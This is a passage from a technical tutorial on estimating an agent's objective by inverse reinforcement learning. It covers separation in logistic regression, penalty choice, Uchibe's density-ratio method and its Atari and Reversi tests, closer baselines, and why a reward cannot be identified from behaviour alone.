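When a logistic regression gives each feature of a transition its own weight and one feature occurs only in the agent's samples, every increase in that feature's weight lowers the loss. This happens in the running example when the goal is missing from the baseline record. It is a case of what statisticians call separation, which occurs when some weighted sum of the features is never negative for the agent's samples, never positive for the baseline's, and nonzero for at least one sample. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) credits Albert and Anderson with proving in 1984 that the best unpenalised fit has at least one infinite weight exactly when the data are separated.

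Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, show what standard software does with such data. They used a survey of visits to a lake in Texas, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had also visited it. The correct weight for the fee is therefore infinite. The software stopped after 15 iterations and reported a weight of 15.98 with a standard error of 602.91, so the fee appeared to have no significant effect. When they fitted a slightly different model to the same data, they got a weight of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, so the effect looked modest and highly significant. Both finite weights depend on where the software stopped.

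Estimates can be infinite even with a large sample. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a regression on about 5.5 million observations. Rusch and colleagues recommend using linear programming to test for separation directly, because the usual symptoms are unreliable. The test is hardly needed for a deep network, since a flexible enough network can separate any two sets of samples with no point in common.

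Rusch and colleagues point out that separation harms only the estimates of the weights and the conclusions people draw from them, not prediction. But an observer who wants to know an agent's objective needs the weights.

### One weight and three penalties

The usual remedy adds a penalty that grows with the weights. Take the running example, with 1,000 transitions from the agent, 900 of which reach the goal, and 1,000 from the baseline, none of which do. Give the classifier a single weight θ that applies only to transitions to the goal, with no constant term. Because the two piles are equally large, θ is the estimated log-ratio for the goal. Apart from a constant, the penalised loss is

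900 ln(1 + exp(−θ)) + (λ/2) θ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

900 / (1 + exp(θ)) = λθ

With no penalty, no finite θ satisfies this equation. Any positive λ gives a finite answer, but the answer depends heavily on λ:

| Penalty λ | Estimated log-ratio if the goal is absent from the baseline record (nats) | Estimated log-ratio if it appears there once (nats) |
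|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.0001 | 13.4 | 6.8 |
| 0 | Infinite | 6.8 |

The first three estimates in the middle column correspond to ratios of about 170, 10,000 and 670,000. They come from the same data, so the penalty alone determines whether the agent seems to have a mild or an overwhelming preference for the goal. With even a single baseline transition to the goal, the estimate would depend much less on the penalty.

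The estimate for λ = 0.01 is close to the true 9.1 nats only by luck. If the baseline reached the goal once in a million tries instead of once in ten thousand, the record would almost certainly look the same and the estimate would again be 9.2 nats, although the true log-ratio would be 13.7. The estimate for λ = 1 is too low even given the available evidence, because 1,000 baseline transitions without the goal already suggest a ratio of at least 300. The penalty hardly matters where both records contain many samples. For example, a second weight, for transitions elsewhere, would be about −2.3 nats under all three penalties.

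A squared penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior in which the log-ratio follows a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√λ, which is 1, 10 or 100 nats for the three penalties. The penalised estimate is the peak of the posterior distribution, so it does not show how wide that distribution is. For λ = 0.01, the central 95% of the posterior runs from about 7 to 25 nats.

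Uchibe averages the loss separately over the agent's samples and the baseline's samples before adding the penalty. If the baseline never reached the goal and λ is fixed, the estimate for the goal then depends only on how often the agent reaches it, whether the baseline missed in ten tries or in ten million.

Firth's correction does not require choosing λ. Its penalty comes from the Fisher information, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights and falls towards zero as a weight goes to infinity. In this example, the correction amounts to adding 0.5 to each count, the remedy for zeros described earlier, and gives 7.5 nats if the goal is absent. The method still contains a prior assumption, which the statistician David Firth chose on mathematical grounds, not from knowledge of agents. Rusch and colleagues mention the view that none of these remedies really solves the inference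 problem.

### Smoothness and limits on slope

A weight penalty treats the goal in isolation, but observers often believe that similar transitions have similar ratios, so baseline samples near the goal would count as evidence about it.

Kernel methods such as RuLSIF express this belief through the bumps they centre on the samples. In *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation*, Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2009) fit the ordinary ratio by least squares, with a penalty of weight λ on functions that are large or change over short distances. In their solution, each of the agent's N_π samples adds a bump of height 1/(λN_π), and mostly negative bumps on the baseline samples lower the total where the baseline is common. Far from every baseline sample, the estimate is therefore the agent's smoothed density divided by λ.

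The width of the bumps determines how far the influence of the baseline data extends. Suppose the baseline moves a system by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent moves it by 6. The largest of 1,000 baseline moves will be about 3.2. A Gaussian bump of width 1 centred there falls to 2% of its peak height at 6, so the baseline data barely affect the estimate. A bump of width 3 falls only to 65%, so the estimate at 6 depends strongly on the data near 3.

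Kanamori and colleagues prove a convergence rate for the ordinary ratio, similar to the one Yamada and colleagues later proved for the relative ratio. Both proofs assume that the kernel's family of functions contains the true ratio. But the ordinary ratio has no cap, so the measure of size and roughness that the method penalises would be at least 9,000 in the running example, and the guarantee may take effect only for very large samples.

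Another option is a Lipschitz limit, which caps how fast the log-ratio can change with distance. Suppose the goal lies three units from a state where the log-ratio is −2.3. If the log-ratio can change by at most 2 nats per unit, it is between −8.3 and 3.7 at the goal. A classifier trained on separated data ends up near the top of that range, because its loss falls as the log-odds for the goal rise. In the running example, a limit of 2 nats per unit would give an estimate of about 3.9 nats (slightly above 3.7, because the fit also raises the log-ratio elsewhere), and a limit of 4 nats per unit would give 9.7.

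Kitazawa proves an upper bound on the error of estimators with limited slope when the true log-ratio also has limited slope. The bound shrinks as N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions, so halving it in five dimensions takes 32 times as many samples. It also grows with the size of the ratio, since the bound on the average absolute error includes the ratio's root mean square as a factor, which is about 90 in the running example. Limiting the slope therefore makes the problem solvable in principle, but the guarantee is weakest for the most capable agents.

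With neural networks, researchers often replace the strict limit with a gradient penalty, which adds the squared slope of the network at selected points to the loss. They commonly choose points on lines between samples from the two sets of transitions. The penalty discourages steep slopes along those lines, but the observer still has to decide how much slope to allow.

### Repeated fits and corrected losses

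A penalty that prevents wild estimates also pulls good ones towards zero. Gruber, Holzleitner and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Saturation in Density Ratio Estimation by Iterated Regularization*, study a consequence called saturation. Smoother ratios should be easier to learn, but beyond a certain point, extra smoothness no longer improves a single penalised fit. In the simplest case, the fit's error shrinks no faster than N^(−2/3).

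One method repeats the fit. The first fit is the usual one, and each later fit penalises the distance from the previous estimate instead of the distance from zero. With enough repetitions, the error provably keeps shrinking faster for smoother ratios, provided that the kernel's family of functions contains the best classifier and that this classifier is smooth in a particular technical sense.

Their tests on known ratios show smaller gains than the theory might suggest. They built ten datasets from mixtures of Gaussians in 50 dimensions and applied four loss functions with and without repetition. The table gives the average error on their measure, for which lower is better:

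| Loss function | One fit | Repeated fits |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 11.205 | 11.198 |
| Exponential | 18.775 | 12.890 |
| Logistic | 11.400 | 11.400 |
| Squared classification loss | 11.810 | 11.400 |

The large gain for the exponential loss comes almost entirely from one dataset, where the error fell from 70.8 to 12.1. Repetition increased the error on four of the other nine datasets. The logistic loss, which Uchibe's method uses, did not improve, though its error fell from 8.83 to 3.94 in a separate test based on breast cancer data.

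Repeating the fit addresses a different problem from separation, and on separated data it gradually removes the penalty's protection. With λ = 1 in the running example, the first fit gives 5.2 nats, the second 6.5 and the tenth 8.8. Further repetitions would raise the estimate without limit, so the number of repetitions determines the answer, as λ did before.

Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, describe a form of overfitting in deep networks that they call train-loss hacking. One part of the training loss falls as the network raises the estimated ratio on the agent's samples. A flexible network can raise it at exactly those points while keeping it low on the baseline's samples, even when the true ratio is modest. Capping the network's output does not help, because the output then stays at the cap.

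Kato and Teshima's correction assumes an upper bound on the true ratio. If the ratio never exceeds 1/C, then b(x) − Cπ(x) is never negative. For any non-negative function ℓ, the average of ℓ under the baseline minus C times its average under the agent must therefore be at least zero. With finite samples, this difference can come out negative, a sign that the network is overfitting. They rewrite the loss so that the difference appears as a separate term, and replace that term with zero whenever it is negative, so making the difference more negative doesn't reduce the loss.

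The test used pairs of Gaussians whose means differ by 1, with 1,000 samples from each. In 10 dimensions, the mean squared error was 1.27 for an ordinary network and 0.83 for the corrected one with the best choice of bound. In 50 dimensions, the errors were 8.7 and 1.6. Always guessing a ratio of 1 would give an error of about 1.7 under the baseline, so in 50 dimensions the correction avoided the ordinary network's large error, but the corrected network learned little about the ratio. In 100 dimensions, a bound that was too loose made the corrected network worse than the ordinary one, with an error of 11.6 against 4.8.

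These distributions are also only half a nat apart. In the running example, if the goal is absent from the baseline record and the model has a free parameter for each outcome, the corrected least-squares loss is lowest when the estimated ratio for the goal is almost exactly 1/C, so the observer would just recover the bound they assumed.

### Linking transitions through reward and value

The reward and value terms in Uchibe's method restrict the estimate in another way, because a state has the same value whichever state the agent reaches it from. An observer can therefore learn about a transition that the baseline almost never makes by watching other transitions to the same destination.

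Suppose that a second state, x′, leads to the same two destinations as x, but the baseline reaches the goal from x′ about once in 300 tries. The value gap of 11.4 nats multiplies the baseline's odds by 90,000, so the agent would miss the goal from x′ about once in 300 tries. With 1,000 transitions from x′ in each record, the observer would see each rare outcome about three times and could estimate the gap to within about 0.8 nats. The estimate would also apply at x, because both states lead to the same destinations. If the baseline instead reached the goal from x′ once in ten tries, the agent would miss it only once in 10,000, and the agent's record would probably contain no misses.

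Sharing features between destinations can do the same work when no such state exists. Suppose that the goal requires two conditions at once, such as a robot holding a part and standing at a bench. The baseline meets each condition once in 100 tries, independently, so it meets both once in 10,000. An observer assumes that each condition adds a fixed amount to a state's value. For transitions out of x, the identity then becomes

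log-ratio = a + w₁ × (holding the part) + w₂ × (at the bench)

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and a collects the terms that depend only on x. The table shows the expected counts per 1,000 transitions for two agents that both reach the goal nine times in ten. The first values each condition separately, and the second values only the combination.

| Next state | Baseline count | First agent's count | First agent's log-ratio | Second agent's count | Second agent's log-ratio |
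|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 0.1 | 900 | 9.1 | 900 | 9.1 |
| Only holding the part | 10 | 49 | 1.6 | 1 | −2.3 |
| Only at the bench | 10 | 49 | 1.6 | 1 | −2.3 |
| Neither | 980 | 3 | −5.9 | 98 | −2.3 |

For the first agent, the bottom three rows are enough to calculate the log-ratio for the goal, even if the baseline record contains no transition to it. Adding the log-ratios for the two single conditions and subtracting the log-ratio for neither condition gives 1.6 + 1.6 − (−5.9) = 9.1 nats, which is the correct value. With 1,000 samples from each source, the typical error is about 0.8 nats.

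The assumption is false for the second agent. The best additive fit puts the log-ratio for the goal at about 4.8 nats instead of 9.1. It also attributes about 3.6 nats of value to each condition on its own, although this agent is indifferent to either one without the other. The observer would report two separate desires because the features cannot represent a desire for both conditions together.

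A careful observer could notice the mistake here, because the fitted model implies that about 17 of the 22 transitions meeting exactly one condition came from the agent, when only 2 did. The observer could add a third feature for the combination, but that feature occurs only in the agent's samples, so the data are separated again and the penalty determines its weight. An observer who adds the feature as a precaution when watching the first agent also loses the estimate that was correct without it.

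For a value function that is a weighted sum of features, extrapolation to the goal is correct under two conditions. The feature difference between the goal and some well-sampled destination must be a combination of differences that both records cover well, and the weighted sum must describe the agent's values at the goal as well as where the samples are. Data can establish the first condition but not the second. Suppose value grows with distance along a track and the first 5 metres add 2.85 nats. Then 20 metres is worth 11.4 nats if value is proportional to distance, 5.7 if it is proportional to the square root of distance, and 45.6 if it is proportional to the square. Enough samples from the first 5 metres would show which curve fits best there, but the agent's preferences could still change further along.

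Deep networks make these assumptions harder to see. Uchibe's earlier method used hand-chosen features, while the later one learns features from Atari screen images, so the network's architecture and training determine which situations share a value. Uchibe could not compare the inferred rewards with the games' own because the reward is not unique, and instead measured how fast a new agent learned when aided by the inferred rewards. This reasonably tests usefulness but does not show whether the inferred values are right for transitions that random play never makes.

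### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Researchers commonly choose λ by cross-validation, keeping the value whose estimate best predicts held-out samples. Kanamori and colleagues choose both λ and the width of their bumps this way, leaving out one sample at a time.

*Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2020) shows that choosing the penalty λ by cross-validation can fail on separated data. If the unpenalised model already predicts the held-out samples perfectly, no penalty can improve on it, and cross-validation selects a penalty of zero. In the paper's example of 79 patients with endometrial cancer, every tumour with newly formed blood vessels was high grade. The estimated weight for that feature was 4.34 with Firth's correction, 7.23 or 7.51 under two common ways of choosing λ, and infinite under two others.

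One proposed method chooses the λ that minimises the estimated error of the weights instead of the predictions, which gives 4.68. This method always selects a positive penalty, but it first needs a provisional finite estimate of the weights. That estimate comes from Firth's correction, which introduces a prior assumption.

In the running example, if the goal never appears in the baseline record, it never appears in a held-out part of that record either, so the held-out loss falls as θ rises and cross-validation selects the smallest penalty tested. If the goal appears once, leave-one-out cross-validation selects a λ of about 0.15, which gives an estimate of about 6.1 nats, 3 nats too low. Early stopping, which ends training when the held-out loss stops improving, also fails when the goal is absent, because that loss keeps falling. Under plain gradient descent, every tenfold increase in training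 time then adds about 2.3 nats to the estimate.

The alternative is to fix the penalty in advance. Šinkovec and colleagues describe a proposal by Sullivan and Greenland to derive it from a range that the analyst considers 95% likely to contain the true odds ratio. In the running example, a range of ±10 nats for the log-ratio gives a λ of about 0.04 and an estimate of 8.0 nats, while a range of ±20 nats gives a λ of about 0.01 and an estimate of 9.2 nats. Doubling the range therefore changes the estimate by only 1.2 nats, a weaker dependence than the earlier table suggests. But choosing a range for the log-ratio already requires an opinion about how strongly the agent might prefer the goal. An observer who knows how the uncontrolled system works would do better to put the prior on the baseline probability, because experiments without the agent can check it.

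## Comparing the agent with a closer baseline

When the baseline record contains too few of the agent's transitions, an experimenter may be able to collect a record that contains enough of them, instead of using a penalty to supply a number. The experimenter can start the baseline from states that the agent reaches, or use a more capable baseline. People who favour this approach blame the comparison rather than the estimator, because the original baseline rarely gets into the same situations as a capable agent.

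### Random actions from states that people reached

Uchibe started the baseline from the agent's states in a study of six Atari games: Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Three people played the games and produced 1.5 million frames. A player who picked actions uniformly at random explored poorly because the games ended too early. So for every state x in the human data, Uchibe took one random action and recorded the next state ỹ, which matched each human transition (x, y) with a baseline transition (x, ỹ).

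The two records therefore contain the same starting states, so the state distributions are equal and Uchibe needed only the classifier that compares transitions. Only the one-step log-ratio remains, and it cannot exceed 2.9 nats against random play with 18 actions. The identity requires only this ratio, however rare x is under ordinary random play.

One random action per state is too few to estimate even that ratio by counting, so Uchibe's network had to pool evidence from similar screens.

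The experimenter must also be able to return the system to a chosen state. A game emulator can reload a saved position, but an experimenter cannot return a rat or a person to an earlier mental state. Uchibe's lecture slides describe studies that used other sources of data. In a robot navigation task, the experimenters supplied both the optimal and the baseline trajectories, ten from each starting point. In another study, they recorded a rat before and after it learned to press the lever indicated by a tone. A rat that has not yet learned the task already moves like a rat, so it is a much closer baseline than random motion.

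Resetting the baseline to chosen states does not help in the running example, because every baseline trial there already starts in state x and still reaches the goal only once in ten thousand trials. Resetting removes the rarity that builds up over many steps, but if a single step is rare, the baseline itself has to become more capable.

### What the Atari and Reversi tests measured

Uchibe used the inferred rewards and values to train new agents by ordinary reinforcement learning and tracked their game scores. In the four main settings, the new agent learned from either the game's own reward or the inferred one, and its value network started from either the inferred values or zero. Each result was an average over ten runs.

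Uchibe also compared two other methods. Behaviour cloning copies the human choices without inferring a reward. PI_LOC, short for Path Integral with Local Optimality, infers a reward by comparing whole human trajectories with nearby noisy ones. Uchibe built the noisy trajectories from the same baseline data.

The second test was the board game Reversi. For the agent's record, Uchibe had three computer players play each other repeatedly and kept the winners' transitions. One player moved at random, one scored positions with hand-set weights on the 64 squares, and one used weights optimised by an evolutionary algorithm. The baseline record came from games between two random players. Each record had 100,000 transitions. The states in the two records did not match, so Uchibe needed both classifiers.

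| Reward for the new agent | Starting values | Atari | Reversi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own | Inferred | Best in all six games | Beat every fixed opponent, but took up to 55,000 games |
| Inferred | Inferred | Slightly above the human scores in Enduro and Seaquest | Fastest learning and highest win rate |
| Game's own | Zero | Learned much more slowly than with inferred values | Lost to agents trained on inferred rewards |
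| Inferred | Zero | Learned more slowly than with inferred values | About as good as with a reward from a slower, model-based method |

In the Atari games, agents trained on the inferred reward ended with lower scores than those trained on the game's own reward. Uchibe did not find this surprising, because the human players were not optimal. PI_LOC did extremely badly on Atari, possibly because it had few trajectories and their lengths varied widely. On Reversi, it performed much closer to the other methods.

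The inferred reward helped particularly in Reversi. The game's own reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and it comes only at the end of the game, after about 60 moves. Uchibe suggests that the inferred reward helped because it gives information throughout the game. Computing the inferred reward took about 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5 hours for the model-based method.

These results show that the inferred quantities help training, but they don't show that Uchibe recovered anyone's objective. Starting a network from inferred values does not change which behaviour the reward favours, and further training can correct mistakes in those values. The values can therefore speed up learning without being accurate, as long as they give training a useful start. The Atari value network also started with image features learned from human play, which the network that started from zero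 lacked, so some of the improvement may have come from those features.

Training on the inferred reward alone is a more direct test, but many rewards can produce a good score. In Reversi, there was no single set of weights to check the inferred reward against. Uchibe knew the weights that two of the players used, but the record mixed winning moves from three players, one of them random.

### A baseline that improves each round

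Uchibe had proposed learning the baseline and the reward together to reduce the method's dependence on one baseline dataset. Uchibe and Doya (2021), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, do this by comparing the agent with a learner that is trying to imitate it. They call this entropy-regularised imitation learning.

In each round, the learner acts in the environment and adds its transitions to the baseline record. Uchibe's two classifiers, one for states and one for transitions, then compare this record with the agent's. The learner trains on the inferred reward and values and begins the next round with a better policy. As the learner's behavior gets closer to the agent's, their samples overlap more and the ratio becomes easier to estimate.

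The model behind the second classifier differs slightly from the earlier one. Let π(u|x) be the agent's probability of taking action u in state x, and m(u|x) the learner's. The agent receives a reward r(x), plus a bonus of 1/κ times the entropy of its action choice, minus 1/η times its KL divergence from the learner. Entropy measures how random the choice is. The optimal behaviour then satisfies

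(1/β) ln[ π(u|x) / m(u|x) ] = r(x) − (1/κ) ln m(u|x) + γE[V(y)] − V(x)

where 1/β = 1/κ + 1/η, and E[V(y)] is the expected value of the next state after action u. If κ goes to infinity, the entropy bonus disappears and the formula reduces to Uchibe's earlier identity, with the learner in place of the fixed baseline.

The term −(1/κ) ln m(u|x) is new and depends only on the learner. If an observer left it out, the reward and value networks would have to fit the learner's action probabilities as if they were part of the agent's objective. Uchibe and Doya can supply the term exactly because the learner is a program that outputs these probabilities.

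Moving that term to the left-hand side makes its role clearer:

(1/κ) ln π(u|x) + (1/η) ln[ π(u|x) / m(u|x) ] = r(x) + γE[V(y)] − V(x)

Apart from a constant, ln π(u|x) is the log-ratio between the agent and a player who chooses uniformly among a fixed set of actions. The method therefore compares the agent with two baselines, a fixed uniform one and the improving learner. In their simulated control tests, Uchibe and Doya set κ to 1 and η to 10, which gives the uniform baseline ten times the learner's weight.

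Uchibe and Doya also train the classifiers on all the transitions the learner has ever produced, not just those from its latest version. The theory would require importance weights to correct for this, but they leave the weights out because earlier researchers had found that training works well without them. The effective baseline is therefore a mixture of good and bad versions of the learner.

On six simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged body run, the method needed less interaction with the environment than five other imitation methods to reach the same performance. The imitated agents had known rewards, but Uchibe and Doya used them to score the learner's behaviour, not to check the inferred reward.

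They also tested whether the classifier that compares states is necessary. Removing it made no significant difference on the one simulated task where they tried this, perhaps because the agent and the learner began in nearly the same states. But removing it worsened the learner's final performance on a task where a robot arm reached for a metal can using camera images. The expert demonstrations started from three arm poses and the learner practised from five, so the learner visited states that the demonstrations didn't cover.

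Uchibe and Doya then applied the method to seven people balancing a long and a short pole. They could not observe the forces people applied, so one version of the method dropped the entropy term and compared only state transitions. This version predicted held-out movements better than the other methods tested. The best performer seemed to use similar rewards for both poles, while another person, who did worse with the short pole, seemed to use different ones.

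Nobody knows those people's true rewards. Dropping the entropy term also causes a problem, because if the learner matched a person exactly, the log-ratio would be zero everywhere and zero reward would satisfy the identity. So the differences between the estimated rewards must come from imperfect imitation, from the older learners whose transitions remain in the record, or from the formula that Uchibe and Doya chose for the reward.

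### Adding back the known part of the ratio

An observer who wants the ratio to the original baseline can recover it from a closer comparison. For any intermediate policy m that gives every relevant action positive probability,

ln[ π(u|x) / b(u|x) ] = ln[ π(u|x) / m(u|x) ] + ln[ m(u|x) / b(u|x) ]

Telescoping estimation uses the same rule with artificial intermediate distributions and has to estimate every term. Here the intermediate is a real policy. If the observer can read the action probabilities of both that policy and the baseline, the last term needs no samples.

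A closer baseline can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In the earlier game with 18 actions and a single winning sequence of 20 moves, random play wins about once in 10²⁵ games. A learner that plays each winning move with probability 0.9 wins 12% of its games, or about 120 in 1,000. Its log-ratio to random play over the winning sequence is 20 × ln(0.9 × 18), or 55.7 nats, which the observer can calculate exactly because the game's own dynamics cancel. The observer then needs samples only to estimate the remaining 2.1 nats between the learner and an agent that always wins.

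An observer who forgot to add the known part would report 2.1 nats instead of 57.8. An observer who could not calculate it would still have the original problem. This happens in the running example, where the baseline is the uncontrolled system and nobody has written down its probabilities. If the closer baseline is a learner that reaches the goal half the time, the value gap of 11.4 nats splits into 2.2 nats between agent and learner and 9.2 nats between learner and baseline. With 1,000 transitions each from the agent and the learner, the observer could estimate the 2.2 to within about 0.1. But the 9.2 still depends on how often the uncontrolled system reaches the goal, which the observer can't estimate from the learner's transitions.

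### How the inferred reward depends on the baseline

The observer could decide to do without those 9.2 nats and treat the closer baseline as the only one. The main objection is that this changes the answer. Using the original identity, without the entropy term, the same agent gives a different value gap for every baseline:

| Baseline's chance of reaching the goal | Agent's ratio for the goal | Inferred value gap (nats) | Typical error with 1,000 samples from each (nats) |
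|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9,000 | 11.4 | Estimate usually infinite |
| 0.01 | 90 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | −2.4 | 0.3 |

As the baseline's ability approaches the agent's, the estimate becomes more precise, but the difference between them shrinks. If the baseline matches the agent, the agent appears indifferent to the goal. If the baseline is better at reaching the goal, the agent appears averse to it.

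In the linearly solvable model, the agent incurs a penalty for departing from one particular baseline, and only that baseline gives the right value gap. A motor-driven pendulum may have a natural motion that takes effort to change. A chess player incurs no such penalty for playing differently from a random mover or a club player, so neither is the uniquely correct baseline. The observer's choice of baseline then determines what they mean by the agent's objective, and more data cannot show which choice is right.

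A weaker agent makes a good baseline if it has the same objective. Suppose its transitions out of x respond half as strongly to the same differences in value. It would reach the goal about 3% of the time, and the inferred value gap would be 5.7 nats, half of the original. Every other value gap at x would also halve, so their signs and relative sizes would stay the same. Only the overall scale would change, and the observer could not have inferred that from the transitions anyway because β is unknown.

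If the weaker agent has different goals, the comparison reveals the difference between the two agents' objectives. If a novice and a master both love winning but only the novice enjoys capturing pieces, the master would look averse to captures by comparison. To tell whether the master dislikes captures or the novice enjoys them, the observer needs to know what the novice wants, which is another inverse reinforcement learning problem.

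Uchibe and Doya's fixed uniform baseline limits this drift. Suppose that in state x of the running example one action leads to the goal and another leads elsewhere. With κ = 1 and η = 10, the inferred gap would be 3.3 if the learner chose the goal once in ten thousand tries, and would fall to 2.2 once the learner matched the agent. The uniform baseline accounts for the remaining 2.2, so the gap would never reach zero. But this result depends on treating the two actions as equally likely by default. An observer who listed five actions that lead elsewhere, instead of one, would have a different uniform baseline and so infer a different gap.

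Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, present a method for continuous actions that depends on the choice of baseline. They train a generative model on the agent's actions and use it to estimate how the log density of those actions varies with small changes in the action. Subtracting the same quantity for a reference policy μ, the baseline here, gives the slope of the action's long-term value. They then infer a correction for each state and work back to the reward.

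The suggested baseline is either a uniform distribution or a Gaussian. Switching from uniform to a Gaussian centred on zero with width σ adds εa²/(2σ²) to the inferred value of an action a, where ε is the temperature (the inverse of β). From the same record of the agent's actions, the inferred value of an action 2σ from zero is now 2ε higher, because such actions are rare under the Gaussian.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared inferred rewards with the true ones on the same samples, which Uchibe did not do. Over six tasks, including mazes and robot manipulation, the average correlation was 0.77 and the average rank correlation was 0.85. The best averages among eight other methods were 0.69 and 0.76. So inferred rewards can track true ones fairly well on standard tasks, though correlations ignore the reward's scale and offset.

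The method still depends on samples from the reference policy. It calculates the value of a state by requiring the agent-to-reference ratio to average 1 over the reference's actions. Importance sampling estimates this same average badly when the reference rarely makes the agent's transitions. If the reference reached the goal as rarely as the baseline does in the running example, most batches of 1,000 samples would contain no transition to the goal, and the value of x estimated from those batches would be 2.3 nats too low on the scaled axis. A reference closer to the agent would reduce this error but would also change the reward that the method infers.

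Economists who study people's choices have a related problem, and often solve it by assuming part of the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such assumption, that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state, which identifies the agent's reward exactly. Suppose a one-step problem has two actions, and one has a reward 3 higher than the other, which is doing nothing. If the known policy is to do nothing, the rewards are 0 for doing nothing and 3 for the other action. If the known policy chooses each action half the time, the rewards are −1.5 and 1.5. Both pairs of rewards explain the same choices, so the result depends on which policy is assumed to have zero expected reward.

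An assumption of this kind can bring back the problem of rare transitions, now in the agent's data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an earlier method needs a reference action with a known reward, typically doing nothing, and enough examples of that action in the data. A capable agent that can gain something at every step may almost never do nothing.

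## Doing without the ratio: likelihood fits and bounds

Every method so far compares the agent with a baseline, and most need a record of what the baseline does. Some researchers do without one and fit a model of choice to the agent's own actions. Others report a set of objectives, or upper and lower limits, instead of a single answer, because many objectives may be consistent with the data.

### Fitting the agent's own choices

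To fit choices, an observer has to record the agent's actions as well as its states, and has to assume some link between reward and choice. The usual assumption is the maximum-entropy model. The agent receives a reward r(x,u) for taking action u in state x, plus a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice, so it takes better actions more often but never rules any out. Economists reach the same formula by assuming that the agent always takes the best action, but that random influences hidden from the observer alter each action's appeal. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the best behaviour satisfies

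ln π(u|x) = r(x,u) + γE[V(y)] − V(x)

The left side contains only the agent's action probabilities, which an observer can estimate with any classifier that predicts actions from states. There is still a baseline, the same uniformly random player as in Uchibe and Doya's method, but the observer knows its probabilities exactly and doesn't need to estimate them from samples.

The inferred gap also changes. If one action in the running example leads to the goal and another leads elsewhere, the gap is ln 9, or 2.2 nats, instead of 11.4, because a record of the agent's choices contains no information about how rarely the uncontrolled system reaches the goal.

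### Three rewards with the same behaviour

Even a perfect fit does not identify the reward. Suppose that the agent stays wherever it ends up, at the goal or elsewhere, with nothing more to decide, and that γ is 0.9. Going elsewhere pays nothing, then or later. All three rewards in the table make the agent choose the goal nine times in ten:

| Reward for the move to the goal | Reward per step at the goal | Chance of choosing the goal | Chance if the goal ejects the agent after one step |
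|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.24 | 90% | 55% |
| 22 | −2.2 | 90% | Almost 100% |

The first agent is rewarded for the move itself. The second is rewarded for being at the goal, and the third is penalized for being there but receives a large reward for going. The discounted total is 2.2 in each case, so no record of the agents' choices in the original system can tell them apart. The last column shows that the three agents behave differently if the system is changed so that the goal sends the agent elsewhere after one step.

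In general, adding c(x) − γE[c(y)] to the reward, for any function c of the state, leaves the behaviour unchanged. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add the converse, that any two rewards producing the same behaviour differ by a term of this form. The observer can choose c freely at every state, so the ambiguity is larger than in the linearly solvable model, where the reward depended only on the state and the observer could add only a single constant.

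### Classification, then regression

One easily found member of this family is the reward ln π(u|x), for which V is zero everywhere and the formula holds exactly. GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, starts from this reward and converts it into the one the observer wants.

The observer has to say which one that is, by choosing a reference policy μ and a number g(x) for each state, and requiring the average reward under μ to equal g(x):

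Σ_u μ(u|x) r(x,u) = g(x)

Setting g to zero gives the economists' assumption that a known policy has an expected reward of zero. The condition leaves exactly one function c, which the method finds by solving

Q(x,u) = ln π(u|x) − g(x) + γE[ Σ_u′ μ(u′|y) Q(y,u′) ]

This is a fixed-point equation, because Q appears on both sides. Q(x,u) is the discounted total of ln π − g for somebody who takes action u in state x and follows μ from then on. The reward is then

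r(x,u) = Q(x,u) − Σ_u′ μ(u′|x) Q(x,u′) + g(x)

In practice, the observer trains a classifier to estimate π and sets Q to zero. The observer then calculates the right-hand side of the fixed-point equation for every recorded transition, fits a new Q to the results by regression, and repeats these two steps with the new Q. No step requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

In the example, let μ go elsewhere from x, and let g be zero in every state. The two values of Q at x are then ln 0.9 and ln 0.1, and their difference is the first reward in the table, 2.2 for the move. If the observer instead sets g to 0.24 at the goal, Q at the goal becomes −2.4, both values of Q at x become −2.3, and the method returns the second reward in the table. The observer's assumption about g therefore determines where the method places the total of 2.2 obtained from the data.

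The choice of reward within the family doesn't matter for comparing policies if the environment and the discount factor stay the same, because every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies. In the table, always going to the goal beats always going elsewhere by 2.2 under all three rewards. An observer who only wants to rank policies in the original environment can use ln π as the reward and skip the second stage.

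Any agent that takes every action with positive probability fits the model perfectly under some reward, so a good fit is no evidence that the agent maximises reward plus entropy.

### Which situations the agent's record must cover

The error bound for GenPQR has two parts, the error in Q and the error in the estimated log-probabilities. A coverage factor multiplies both, and it is finite only under three conditions:

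- The agent sometimes takes every action that the reference policy takes.
- The agent visits the states where the reference policy would end up in the long run.
- The reference policy, in the long run, visits the states that the agent reaches.

A capable agent can easily violate all three. Suppose an agent balances a pole by pushing nearly all the time, and the reference policy never pushes. Under the reference policy, the pole falls and stays down. The agent never visits that state, and the balanced states it does visit play no part in the reference policy's long-run behaviour.

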